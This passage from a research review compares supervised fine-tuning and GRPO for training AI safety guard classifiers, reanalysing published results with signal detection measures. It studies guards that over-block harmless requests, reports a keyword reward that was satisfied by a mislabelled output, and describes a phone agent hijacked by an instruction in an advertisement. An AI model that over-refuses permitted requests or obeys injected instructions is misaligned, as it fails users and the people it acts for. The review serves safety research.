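The GRPO data could not include any SFT examples, because the model might have memorized them and would then earn the reward without learning anything. Some of the harmless inputs also had to come from new sources. When Huang and colleagues drew them from the same kind of data as in SFT, the model earned almost perfect rewards during training but became less accurate on harmless test inputs.

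A likely reason is that GRPO learns only from inputs where the rollouts give different answers. Familiar harmless questions contribute nothing because the model gets them right every time. If most of the remaining inputs are harmful, training pushes the model towards answering "harmful". Unfamiliar harmless inputs have the opposite effect, because the over-cautious SFT model often flags them and is rewarded when it doesn't. The choice of data can therefore determine whether GRPO makes a guard stricter or more lenient, even if the reward weights false positives and false negatives equally.

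Before using the AI judge, the team tried a keyword reward, which rose close to its maximum within the first few training steps. Rewards rose more slowly under the AI judge. In one example, a user asked for places in Britain that sell alcohol without checking age. The guard labelled the request harmless, then explained that answering it could enable underage drinking and break the law. The keyword reward accepted this output, although a product that acts on the label would have let the request through.

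### Separating the threshold from the skill

The two accuracies don't immediately show whether GuardAdvisor got better at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones or only moved its threshold. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, offers a way to separate the two. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to chatbots that refuse requests, and the same formulas work for a guard that flags them. Let $H$ be the guard's recall, $FA$ its false-alarm rate, and $z$ the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

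$$d'=z(H)-z(FA),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(FA)\,]$$

The separation $d'$ is the same measure used in the comparison of Arabic-speaking assistants, and it again assumes two bell curves of equal width. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between their peaks. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses both measures to study when language models act, and calls a positive $c$ conservative, meaning that the model acts less readily. A guard with a positive $c$ flags less readily.

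After SFT, GuardAdvisor flagged 97.78% of harmful inputs ($z=2.01$) and 31.01% of harmless ones ($z=-0.50$), which gives $d'=2.51$ and $c=-0.76$. The table shows the same calculation for every row, along with the results of applying the rates to 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

| Training | Separation $d'$ | Criterion $c$ | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
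| SFT only | 2.51 | −0.76 | 98 | 3,070 | 3% |
| + GRPO, 1 new dataset | 2.43 | −0.53 | 96 | 2,451 | 4% |
| + GRPO, 7 new datasets | 2.16 | 0.07 | 84 | 1,235 | 6% |
| + GRPO, balanced categories as well | 2.73 | 0.29 | 86 | 487 | 15% |

The criterion moved by more than one standard deviation and the separation by 0.22, so most of the change is a shift towards leniency. Raising the SFT model's threshold until it caught 86 of the 100 harmful requests would have cut its false alarms from 3,070 to about 760. The final model caught the same number with 487 false alarms. At that false-alarm rate, the SFT model would have caught about 80. The improvements are real, but much smaller than they appear from the raw accuracies.

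The rows in between are harder to reconcile with the idea that GRPO makes a classifier better at telling the two kinds of input apart. Separation fell a little with one new dataset and a lot with seven, so at those points GRPO had made the guard both more lenient and worse at distinguishing the inputs. The learning algorithm was the same in all three rows, and separation rose above the SFT level only after the team balanced the categories in the data.

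An operator might still prefer the final model. Few products could work with a guard that raises 3,070 false alarms to catch 98 harmful requests, and the final recipe removes 2,583 of those alarms while missing 12 more harmful requests. But the operator could have achieved most of that trade-off without reinforcement learning, by adjusting a threshold on the label's probability. This probability is available as a score because GuardAdvisor writes its label before its explanation, and adjusting the threshold takes minutes.

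### How far to trust the separation figures

Huang and colleagues report an accuracy that counts an answer as correct only if an AI judge finds the label right and the explanation consistent with it. Some of the 31% of harmless inputs that the SFT model got wrong may therefore have had the right label but an inconsistent explanation. If 5 of those 31 percentage points were such cases, the false-alarm rate based on labels alone was 26% and the SFT model's separation was 2.65, which leaves a gain of only 0.08 for the final recipe. GRPO rewarded the guard for keeping its explanations consistent with its labels, so the SFT model probably lost more points to inconsistent explanations than the final model did.

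The assumption of equal widths matters just as much. If the scores of harmful inputs spread 1.24 times as widely as those of harmless ones, moving the SFT model's threshold would reproduce the final row exactly, with no gain in skill. If the harmless scores spread more widely, the gain is larger than 0.22. One pair of rates per model isn't enough to tell which is true. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) fits curves with unequal widths to three language models that answered factual questions, which requires graded confidence scores and many trials. Cacioli also found that raising the temperature, a setting one might expect to act like a threshold, changed both the criterion and the ability to discriminate. Researchers should measure what happens when they move a guard's threshold rather than rely on the formula alone.

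Chance is a smaller concern. Accounting only for random variation in a test set of this size, the gain would be between about 0.1 and 0.35. This range doesn't include differences between training runs, which nobody measured.

It is also unclear which skill improved. The harmless test inputs include 1,000 questions that a chatbot can't answer honestly, such as requests for live data, and 700 with typing errors and other noise. Training on a better balance of categories may have taught GuardAdvisor that these are harmless. That would raise the separation, but it has little to do with recognizing disguised harm, such as a burglary manual inside a short story. The harmful test inputs include 800 jailbreaks or other prompts from a jailbreak dataset, but the ablation doesn't score them separately. The 12 points the guard lost on harmful inputs could have come mainly from disguised requests, in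 which case the second stage made it worse at nuanced harm while improving its average.

### Twelve guards for prescriptions

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of medication safety, reports the same pair of rates for twelve models, so it can show whether GuardAdvisor's shift is typical. The study trained guards to judge whether a prescription is safe for a particular patient. Ibuprofen is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin, so the harm depends on context, not wording. Claude generated the 5,001 cases from drug reference works, and medical students checked about a tenth of them.

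For GRPO, a program computed the reward by comparing the guard's verdict and list of risks with stored labels, most of which are AI-generated. It penalized missed dangers more than any other error. The table shows five of the twelve models.

| Model | Unsafe cases flagged, SFT → GRPO | Safe cases flagged, SFT → GRPO | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 98.4% → 95.5% | 24.6% → 12.9% | 2.83 → 2.83 |
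| Qwen3Guard 8B | 96.3% → 98.4% | 16.9% → 28.3% | 2.74 → 2.72 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 95.3% → 98.4% | 15.4% → 40.1% | 2.69 → 2.40 |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 96.3% → 97.6% | 17.4% → 13.1% | 2.73 → 3.10 |
| MedGemma 4B | 97.9% → 98.2% | 26.0% → 16.3% | 2.68 → 3.08 |

Khosravi and colleagues cite Qwen3 4B's halved false alarms as a success for GRPO and describe the rise in Qwen3Guard 8B's as over-blocking. By this measure, Qwen3 4B became more lenient and Qwen3Guard 8B stricter, but neither got better or worse at judging prescriptions. Llama Guard 2 and MedGemma did improve, catching more danger with fewer false alarms, and ShieldGemma got worse.

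Six of the twelve models became clearly stricter, perhaps because the reward penalized missed dangers more heavily than other errors. Standard GRPO would largely cancel that difference because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. Khosravi and colleagues divided by the spread across the whole batch, so the heavier penalty kept its effect.

Over all twelve models, GRPO raised the separation by about 0.16 on average. The test set has only 729 cases, so a change of a few tenths in one model could be chance, but the average is modest evidence for the second stage. The team also tried a supervised alternative from the same starting point, training each guard for one more epoch to write out a check of every risk, with the evidence first, before giving its verdict. That raised the separation by about 0.18 on average, slightly more than GRPO, even though GRPO had the advantage of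 about 1,000 hard cases added to its training set.

GRPO's strongest result is on allergies and adverse reactions, where F1 rose in every model, by 2.2 to 25 points. These dangers take several steps to recognize. For example, a patient's penicillin allergy can make a cephalosporin, a related antibiotic, risky even though the prescription never mentions penicillin. Some of the gain could come from models flagging this category more readily, since F1 can't separate that from better recognition. The result still fits the theory that a label reward helps when a guard already makes the right inference in some of its rollouts.

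### What a fair control needs

The easiest way to improve these experiments would be to retune the SFT model's threshold before comparing it with other models. Researchers can set both models to the same false-alarm rate on validation data, say 5%, and compare how much harmful content each catches on the test set. For a guard that reasons before classifying, they would have to average its scores over several sampled traces.

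*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Its guard gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100, and the team used validation data to tune thresholds for three levels of strictness. An AI judge with a rubric wrote the target scores, which the team then adjusted to agree with the labels in public datasets. SFT on these scores reached an average F1 of 77.9 on prompts and 77.7 on replies. GRPO with a reward for the right category and an accurate score raised these to 81.8 and 80.3. Since the team tuned the thresholds, a simple shift in the scores is unlikely to explain the gain.

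When the reward covered only the category, F1 fell to 69.7 on prompts and 65.8 on replies, well below SFT. Nothing in that reward kept the risk scores accurate, and a threshold works poorly on inaccurate scores. The theory predicts this damage when a developer rewards only verdicts and later wants to adjust the operating point.

SFT should also get the same data as reinforcement learning. For GuardAdvisor, this would mean continuing SFT on the new harmless datasets with the categories balanced. This control would need no new annotation, because the AI judge already compares each output with a stored label and a reference explanation, and SFT can train on both. Huang and colleagues found that more SFT data made their guard more cautious, but they enlarged the whole training set. Adding mainly unfamiliar harmless inputs could well have had the opposite effect. Lin and colleagues avoided a difference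 in data by using the same samples in both stages, and their gains were close to zero when the label came first.

Even with the same data, the second stage adds training time. GRPO with eight rollouts per input has the model write eight outputs and then trains on all of them, while a pass of SFT trains on one. An equal-compute control would run SFT for several more passes, or spend the same budget on a larger model or on generating better explanations. More passes may not help. In *MedGuardBench*, another epoch on the original SFT targets left false alarms roughly unchanged, which suggests that the supervised check of each risk worked because of what the guard learned to write. But only an equal-compute comparison can rule out the simpler explanation that the guard just needed more training.

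Finally, each recipe needs several training runs with different random seeds. In the Arabic study, two DPO runs on the same examples ended up far apart, so a gain of 0.4 points in F1 from one run of each model is weak evidence that one recipe is better. Ding and colleagues averaged three runs with different seeds, but they sampled at a temperature of 1, so these may have been three tests of one trained model, which would measure the randomness of its answers but not of training.

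The comparison should report results on nuanced harmful inputs separately, alongside results on harmless inputs that resemble them. A guard could catch six more harmful requests per hundred at the same false-alarm rate, as GuardAdvisor may have done, without catching any more of the disguised ones.

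## Tests on unfamiliar policies, harms and disguises

A guard model can do well on a benchmark that resembles its training data and still fail when an operator rewrites a rule or users invent a new disguise. Supporters of reinforcement learning expect it to help most in these cases. A model rewarded for correct verdicts might learn to apply whatever policy it reads, while SFT might only teach a model to repeat the verdicts of one policy. The experiments below test this with new harm categories, new rules, changed policies and unfamiliar phone apps. Their rewards come from stored labels, software checks or other models, not from people comparing two outputs.

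### Missing categories and disguised requests

In one public test set, a user describes an abandoned lodge in a ski resort and asks how to live there rent-free without anyone noticing. The test set labels the request as criminal planning, but ShieldGemma does not flag it. The *RSafe* paper attributes this to ShieldGemma's training, which covered only dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. RSafe, a guard model built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, receives a list of categories with every message and reasons through them before it answers.

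The team trained it with GRPO on about 10,000 examples from six public datasets, with no SFT stage. The reward depended partly on whether the model reasoned before answering and partly on whether its answer matched the stored label. The held-out test was WildGuardTest, whose training split the team did not use. It contains plain prompts and adversarial ones, in which the writer disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look suspicious. The adaptive version in the last row is the same trained model with the test set's harm categories listed in its prompt.

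| Guard | Adversarial, accuracy | Adversarial, F1 | Plain, accuracy | Plain, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 89.3 | 87.2 |
| RSafe | 77.9 | 66.8 | 87.1 | 84.5 |
| RSafe, adaptive | 79.1 | 71.7 | 91.1 | 89.9 |

The paper gives no false-alarm rates for this test, but accuracy $A$ and F1 together determine how much harm a guard caught. As a share of all the messages in the test, the harmful messages it flagged come to

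$$t=\frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F_1)}$$

Every error is either a missed harm or a false alarm, so the formula gives the change in both between two guards tested on the same messages. Per 100 adversarial prompts, RSafe caught about two more harmful ones than Llama Guard 3 and wrongly flagged about two fewer harmless ones. On plain prompts, it did slightly worse on both. This is the pattern one would hope for from a guard that reasons about disguised harm.

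Adding the test set's categories to the prompt, which required no training, caught about four more harmful prompts per 100 in each group. It also added about three false alarms per 100 adversarial prompts, but almost none among the plain ones.

These results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because RSafe and Llama Guard 3 differ in base model, training data and method. Measuring that effect would require comparing RSafe with an SFT model trained on the same 10,000 examples, and with the original Qwen model using RSafe's prompt.

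The team tested reduced versions of RSafe only on the six benchmarks whose training data the team had used. XSTest's scores vary widely between versions, so averaging the other five is safer. The prompted model, without reinforcement learning, had an average F1 of 76.0. A version that kept reinforcement learning but dropped the guided reasoning reached 76.3, and the full model reached 81.9. On familiar data, this fits the theory that a label reward does little for a guard that gives only a verdict and more for one that reasons first.

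### Rules that an operator writes

Many companies want to enforce rules that no safety taxonomy contains. A shop may forbid its chatbot from offering discounts, or want it to pass a customer to a human only after the fourth request. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained guard models to check conversations against such rules.

The researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with language models, and combined them into 40,000 policies. Language models also wrote the training conversations and labelled them one rule at a time, which is easier than the guard's task of reading a full policy and deciding whether the chatbot broke any rule in it. SFT used 40,000 of these samples and 40,000 from existing safety datasets, and a third of the samples included written reasoning. GRPO then used 11,000 samples from the same mixture and rewarded each rollout's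 reasoning and verdict, with the reward for the new rules depending on the AI-written labels.

The test set has 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training data. The median policy has ten rules, compared with four in training, and some violations only become clear over several turns. An ablation with a 4-billion-parameter model comes closest to isolating the effect of the second stage. Both trained versions learned only from the custom-rule data, so ordinary safety prompts were unfamiliar to them too. The scores are F1.

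| Training | Unseen rules | Ordinary safety test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 41.0 |
| SFT on 40,000 labels | 75.9 | 53.2 |
| SFT on 40,000 labels, some with reasoning, then GRPO | 75.4 | 68.0 |

On unseen rules, all of the improvement came from label-only SFT. Adding written reasoning and GRPO lowered the score by half a point, which is well within chance for 543 conversations. On the safety test, adding them raised the score by 14.8 points, which suggests that reasoning helps a guard apply what it has learned to a different domain. However, some or all of that gain could come from SFT on the reasoning rather than from GRPO, because the two were added together. In GuardReasoner's ablation, written reasoning added several times as much as the preference stage.

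The variety of rules in the training data mattered far more. When Hoover and colleagues ran SFT and GRPO on safety data alone, F1 on unseen rules was only 33.3. GuardReasoner, which also had a second training stage on ordinary safety data, scored 22.0 on this test with reasoning and 51.1 without it. A second stage on a fixed set of harms evidently doesn't teach a guard to follow new rules.

The test is weaker evidence about nuanced harm than its difficulty suggests, because the developers removed ambiguous rules and the human annotators agreed on all 25 test items they checked together. Guards fail here mostly because they lose track of a long policy or miscount turns, whereas the locksmith scene is hard because reasonable people disagree about it. The study also reports F1 without false-alarm rates.

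### One image, several policies

A test can keep an image the same and change only the policy. A museum display of guns, for example, is acceptable under a policy that allows educational content but not under one that bans all weapons. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) built such a test from about 120 images. They used an image editor to make a nearly identical safe version of each unsafe image, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled every image under five policies, from L1, which permits every image, to L5, which forbids even an embrace.

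In one experiment, the team trained a model on a single policy, by SFT or by reinforcement learning with a label reward, and tested it on all five. The last column below shows the average of the published scores for the four policies the model was not trained on. Scores are F1, except for L1, where they are accuracy because L1 has no unsafe images.

| Training policy | Method | Score on that policy | Average on the other four |
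|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | None | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| L1 | SFT | 100 | 0 |
| L1 | Reinforcement learning | 50.0 | 48.1 |
| L4 | None | 70.9 | 43.9 |
| L4 | SFT | 73.7 | 44.2 |
| L4 | Reinforcement learning | 75.2 | 43.7 |
| L5 | None | 70.3 | 44.1 |
| L5 | SFT | 84.4 | 43.5 |
| L5 | Reinforcement learning | 72.9 | 42.6 |

Piao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning reduces overfitting to the training policy. The L1 rows support this less than they seem to, because L1 permits everything and every training label under it is "safe". A model that always answers "safe" under L1 has therefore learned the policy correctly. The model trained with rewards still flagged half the images, so it had hardly learned the policy.

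In the more informative L5 rows, SFT gained 14 points on its own policy and did about as well as reinforcement learning on the other four. Under L5, 59% of the images are unsafe, so a program that flagged every image would have an F1 of 74. The untrained model and the one trained with reinforcement learning both scored lower. In this experiment, reinforcement learning left the guard's scores close to the untrained model's and did not make it better at unfamiliar policies.

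Staying close to the original model does have value. The supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* argues that applying a new policy is a form of following instructions, and that SFT on text unlike the model's own can damage this ability, while reinforcement learning only adjusts outputs the model already produces. A second comparison supports the argument. Another team trained QwenGuard by SFT on the LlavaGuard project's training set, and Piao and colleagues trained the same kind of model on that set by reinforcement learning alone.

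| Test | Untrained | SFT (QwenGuard) | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard's own test | 57.1 | 84.6 | 71.8 |
| UnsafeBench, another image safety test | 41.7 | 43.6 | 62.4 |
| The five policies | 48.7 | 32.8 | 45.6 |
| General questions about images | 56.9 | 36.0 | 57.0 |

SFT clearly beat reinforcement learning on the familiar test but did worse on all the others. QwenGuard also kept answering in the fixed format it had learned, even when a user asked a simple multiple-choice question. Some of the damage may therefore come from how the other team wrote its training answers, and better SFT data could avoid it. Even so, this is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning protects a guard against overfitting.

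Reinforcement learning didn't lower false alarms. All images are acceptable under L1, so every image a guard flags there is a false alarm. The untrained model flagged 53% of the images, QwenGuard 84%, and the guard trained by reinforcement learning 56%. Across the five policies, that last guard scored about three points below the model it started from.

Piao and colleagues also tested a complete two-stage guard, and its second stage raised F1 on UnsafeBench from 67.0 to 72.2. But their SFT stage taught the model to describe unsafe images in detail without giving any verdicts. The second stage was therefore the model's first training on verdicts, and SFT on the same verdicts might have raised F1 as much. The gain was also uneven across categories, with F1 rising by 17 points on hateful images and falling by 11 on illegal activity.

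Another team, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), later tested the reward-trained guard on their own policies in *PolicyShiftGuard*. They paired 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 cases, so that nearly every image is acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. Besides F1, they report a policy shift score, which takes two cases with the same image and opposite correct answers and counts them as a success only if the guard gets both right.

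The guard from Piao and colleagues had an average F1 of 51.0 on this benchmark, compared with 20.6 for the untrained model. Its policy shift score was 4.0, and the untrained model's was 4.8. By the formula used for RSafe, it flagged about 54 more cases per 100 than the untrained model on one half of the benchmark, and 26 of those flags were wrong. Training made it much more likely to flag images but no better at recognizing which policy applied. Part of its gain on UnsafeBench, where only F1 is available, may also come from flagging more images.

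Song and colleagues also ran a second stage of reinforcement learning on guards that reason before answering. They call it a diagnostic and apparently used a process reward model, which scores the steps in the reasoning. On twelve policies held out of training, the 7-billion-parameter guard's F1 rose from 49.7 to 52.3 and its policy shift score from 41.4 to 46.8. Its accuracy stayed at 63.0% because it caught two more violations per 100 cases but also raised two more false alarms. The 3-billion-parameter guard got slightly worse on all three measures.

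This result is disappointing for guards that reason before answering, and the reasoning itself seems to have been part of the problem. A 7-billion-parameter guard trained by SFT to answer immediately reached an F1 of 57.9 on the same held-out policies, with a policy shift score of 57.5. If the written reasoning is wrong about the image or the rule, rewarding the better rollouts can help only to a limited extent.

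### Harm that depends on earlier steps

Some harms can't be detected from a single message or screen. Suppose a user asks an AI agent on a phone to send money to a number that a friend has texted. Several screens later, the agent picks a different recipient because it follows an instruction in an advertisement. The payment screen looks the same whether or not the recipient is the right one, so a guard needs a record of whom the user meant to pay.

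In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) trained two small guards for this task, with 2 billion and 1.6 billion parameters. Before each action, the guard updates a short record of what the user has authorised, labels the action safe or unsafe, and decides whether to block it. The guard labels an action unsafe only if that action does the damage, such as confirming a payment. It may block earlier, starting with the first action that can't be explained by the user's request.

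A larger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote the records, reasoning and decisions for the 21,605 steps used in SFT. GRPO then rewarded correct labels and well-timed blocks. The team had built 32 apps that recorded the effect of every action, so the rewards were based on harm that had occurred in the simulation. An AI verifier judged whether each effect went beyond what the user had authorised. The reward used unusually reliable labels, but no human preferences.

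The test has 210 harmful runs, each paired with a harmless one in which the user had authorised the same operation. This pairing makes it a good test of over-blocking. In the table, an early block is one made before any evidence justifies it.

| Guard | Harmful actions blocked | Blocked and labelled unsafe | Early blocks | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, SFT | 81.0% | 71.4% | 11.0% | 14.3% |
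| Qwen 2B, SFT + GRPO | 79.7% | 76.2% | 5.2% | 15.7% |
| LFM 1.6B, SFT | 77.2% | 59.3% | 9.7% | 24.3% |
| LFM 1.6B, SFT + GRPO | 70.0% | 58.3% | 3.8% | 16.2% |

Zhang and colleagues report that GRPO raised interception by 4.8 points for the larger guard, counting an action only if the guard both labels it unsafe and blocks it. But the guard blocked a slightly smaller share of harmful actions than before. GRPO therefore mainly taught it to give labels that matched its decisions, which makes no difference to a user whose payment it blocks.

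The smaller guard became more lenient, interrupting fewer harmless tasks and missing more harm. Calculated from the table's rates, separation fell from about 1.9 to 1.8 for the larger guard and rose from about 1.4 to 1.5 for the smaller. These figures are rough because one rate counts actions and the other counts whole tasks, but neither guard seems to have become much better at telling harmful runs from harmless ones. The reward penalised a missed violation twice as heavily as a needless block, but neither guard became clearly stricter, perhaps because standard GRPO largely cancels such differences in penalty.

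Both guards' timing improved, with early blocks falling by more than half. The improvement carried over to apps the guards had never seen, where the rate fell from 12.7% to 5.9% in one guard and from 11.3% to 4.4% in the other. The larger guard's agreement with the labels rose 9.3 points on familiar apps but only 3.0 on new ones. So at this size, the second stage improved when the guard stepped in but taught it little about what counts as harm.

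The study also measured how often rewards varied within a group, since GRPO learns from that variation. For the larger guard, 90% of the groups from harmless steps consisted entirely of decisions to allow the action, and only 8% had any variation in reward, compared with 96% of the groups from harmful actions. The smaller guard still made mistakes on harmless steps after SFT, so its groups varied more and GRPO could correct some of those mistakes. The larger guard's results on harmless steps show the loss of training signal that theory predicts when rollouts agree.

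The information in the guard's record made a larger difference than the second training stage. In a separate experiment, the team tested a guard trained with SFT alone on 35 pairs of cases in which the agent performs the same action with and without the user's authorisation. With the full record, the guard handled both cases correctly in 22 pairs. When the team removed the list of what the user had authorised, that fell to 7, a loss that reinforcement learning cannot repair because the guard no longer has the evidence it needs.

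### Harder examples for supervised training

Developers can also keep the same training method and search for examples that are difficult for the classifier. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, used reinforcement learning for this search. The classifier, a small model with 300 million parameters, learned only by supervised training.

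The team trained the classifier and ranked its training examples by loss. They discarded the 20% with the highest loss as probable labelling errors and kept the remaining examples with above-average loss, which were hard but learnable. They fine-tuned a larger language model on these and used it to write 10,000 new examples for the classifier. In the variant with reinforcement learning, they used GRPO to reward the larger model for examples on which the classifier had a high loss. The table shows the results on ToxicChat, whose training split was part of the data.

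| Classifier's training data | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| + examples from the fine-tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| + examples after GRPO on the generator | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| + examples after a second round of GRPO | 0.470 | 0.694 |

The fine-tuned generator helped the classifier rank messages, raising its AUPRC, but left it with a poor threshold and a lower F1. Reinforcement learning brought no further improvement, and a second round made the results worse.

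Ilin and colleagues found the reason when they read the generated text. The generator would write a harmful prompt when asked for a harmless one, or a harmless prompt when asked for a harmful one. Suppose a harmful prompt is labelled "safe" and the classifier correctly gives it only a 2% chance of being safe. The loss is 3.9, compared with 0.69 for a correctly labelled borderline prompt that the classifier puts at even odds, so the mislabelled prompt gets more than five times the reward. The classifier then trained on these wrong labels. A method that rewards difficulty therefore needs an independent check that the labels are still right.

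The simpler supervised steps worked better. Examples from the fine-tuned generator raised AUPRC from 0.704 to 0.751 on one test set outside this training mixture and recall from about 72% to 78% on another. The second set contains only harmful prompts, so it can't be used to measure false alarms. In a separate experiment, keeping only synthetic examples that resembled real ones raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.55 to 0.77. That filter used real ToxicChat messages, so it improved the fit to familiar data and may not help with new disguises.

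Song and colleagues constructed hard examples directly. Each of their training pairs has one image and two policies, one that blocks it ($q^+$) and one that lets it pass ($q^-$). Three AI models listed what was visible in the image, and a program applied the written rules to produce the labels. Besides ordinary SFT, the guard trained on a loss that compares its scores $s$ for "unsafe" under the two policies:

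$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=\max\big(0,\;m-[\,s(q^+)-s(q^-)\,]\big)$$

The loss is zero when the score under the blocking policy is higher by at least the margin $m$. It resembles a reward model's loss, but it compares two inputs rather than two outputs for the same input. Like DPO on bare labels, it needs no human preferences.

On the held-out policies, this stage raised the 7-billion-parameter guard's F1 from 57.9 to 67.0 and its policy shift score from 57.5 to 70.4, far more than reinforcement learning had added to the reasoning version. The 3-billion-parameter guard hardly changed. Without the pair loss, the same stage lowered the larger guard's average F1 over familiar and held-out policies from 72.9 to 59.2. Continued SFT on hard examples can therefore make a guard worse, and using it as the only control would make almost any second stage look better than it is.

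Adding the pair loss made the guard catch eight more violations per 100 held-out cases, but it also wrongly blocked five more acceptable images. If about half the cases are violations, as the other models' scores suggest, its false-alarm rate rose from roughly 11% to 21%, and its separation stayed near 1.1. The guard had been too lenient before, catching fewer than half the violations, so flagging more often would by itself get more pairs right. With the pair loss, it still judged only 70% of the held-out cases correctly, compared with 90% for people.

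Paired examples can also help reinforcement learning. Piao and colleagues' guard scored 49.4 overall on the five policies when trained on unsafe images together with edited safe versions, up from 45.6 when trained without the pairs. Under the policy that permits everything, the share of images it flagged fell from 56% to 46%. Both runs used the same reward, but the guard scored higher than the untrained model only when trained with the edited pairs.

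## A study on production moderation data at Meta

Most of the guard models described so far were trained on public datasets or text generated by other models. In the Meta study, Liu and colleagues used data from the company's products, with labels from its expert reviewers. They trained classifiers for three kinds of policy violation, which they call Task1, Task2 and Task3 without naming the policies.

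The team's sample prompt gives the model an account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model answers a question at each step of a policy, then decides whether there is a violation. One question in the reward is whether the reasoning compared two profile images correctly, so at least one task may involve impersonation. Such decisions depend on several facts in combination, which makes them closer to nuanced harm than most benchmark prompts are. However, the team reports results by task and gives no separate score for disguised violations.

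The team used GRPO, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also reads images. The human signal came mainly from expert labels, which the team used as a label reward. Some runs also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, using an AI judge or, for Task3, human annotations. This is human feedback only in a loose sense, because nobody compared two outputs.

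### A few hundred labels against tens of thousands

For the main comparison, the team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SFT alone, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning alone. They varied the amount of SFT data but kept the reinforcement learning sets small, at 661 examples for Task1, 836 for Task2 and 200 for Task3.

Reinforcement learning alone often matched or beat SFT on tens of thousands of examples. Adding reinforcement learning to an SFT model trained on thousands of examples typically raised R@P90 by 5 to 15 percentage points. The gain shrank as the SFT data grew into the tens of thousands.

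This is better evidence than most of the F1 gains in earlier experiments, because a model can't raise its R@P90 just by flagging more or fewer messages.

Liu and colleagues think the gain shrinks because heavy SFT ties the model to learned patterns and leaves reinforcement learning little room to explore. The way GRPO works supports this, since the model gets no training signal from the label when all its rollouts agree. A simpler explanation is that a model with more training data has fewer errors left to correct. Either way, a developer who already has tens of thousands of good labels has the least to gain from a second stage.

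The tenfold advantage in data efficiency is harder to interpret, because the two methods were trained on different data. The reinforcement learning examples were a small, high-quality set that the team sampled the same way as its ground-truth standard. Expert reviewers produce only a few hundred labels a week, so the tens of thousands of SFT labels probably came from a cheaper process. A few hundred accurate examples that closely resemble the test data might have helped SFT too. The paper's discussion of its results doesn't include the natural control, which is SFT on the same 661, 836 or 200 examples.

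Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) independently ran this control on public data in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained three Qwen3 models on the same 500 examples from OpenAI's moderation dataset, using either SFT on the labels or GRPO with a label reward. The table shows accuracy on the rest of that dataset and on XSTest, a separate dataset not used in training.

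| Test | Model size | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 1.7B | 82.2% | 83.7% | 87.8% |
| OpenAI moderation | 4B | 74.1% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 8B | 81.8% | 88.1% | 88.8% |
| XSTest | 1.7B | 74.9% | 76.0% | 79.8% |
| XSTest | 4B | 80.9% | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| XSTest | 8B | 83.6% | 86.8% | 86.2% |

With equal data, GRPO's advantage was about 4 points for the smallest model. For the largest model, which is close in size to Meta's models, it was less than 1 point on familiar data and slightly negative on XSTest. The GRPO models reasoned before answering, while the SFT models answered without reasoning first, so these gains don't come purely from reinforcement learning.

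These results don't refute Meta's claim. If accuracy rises slowly with more labels, SFT could need many extra examples to gain one point. Meta's policies also take several steps to apply, which probably makes reasoning more useful than it is on short public prompts. But the public results give no reason to expect a large gain in accuracy when both methods get the same labels.

### Which answers changed

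Liu and colleagues also tested what the second stage had taught the model. On Task2, they sampled up to 32 answers per input from the SFT model and from the same model after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@N, the share of inputs on which at least one of $N$ answers is right, and maj@N, the share on which at least half are right.

Reinforcement learning raised maj@N from 0.72 to 0.82 with one sample and from 0.77 to 0.83 with 32 samples. The reinforced model's usual answers came closer to the best answers the SFT model gave in many attempts. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest, in line with earlier work on other tasks, that reinforcement learning mainly helps a model choose better among answers it could already give.

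Training must have changed the model's most common verdict from wrong to right on a fair number of inputs, as well as making its verdicts more consistent. If training had only made the model repeat the SFT model's most common verdict every time, its accuracy with one sample would have risen to about 0.77, but it reached 0.82.

It is harder to tell whether the model could "already give" those answers when only two are possible. A model that gives the right label 5% of the time on an input has an 81% chance of producing it at least once in 32 attempts, and a model that guesses at random will almost always produce it. A high pass@N is a sign of ability in mathematics, where guesses are seldom right, but in yes/no moderation nearly any improvement will look like better selection among answers the model could already give.

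To find out whether the second stage taught the model to recognise hidden harm, someone would have to read the SFT model's traces and check whether its occasional correct verdicts came from sound reasoning or luck.

### Reasoning that shrinks or follows the label

In training runs where the reward depended almost entirely on a correct verdict, the reward soon plateaued and the model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50.

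Part of the cause may be that GRPO, in its common form, averages each output's update over its tokens. Each token in a correct 50-token answer then gets five times as strong a push as each token in a correct 250-token answer, so outputs tend to get shorter if most answers are correct. Meta's team switched to treating each output as a whole to reduce this bias. Their runs also had no drift penalty. Such a penalty might have kept the model closer to its original, longer style.

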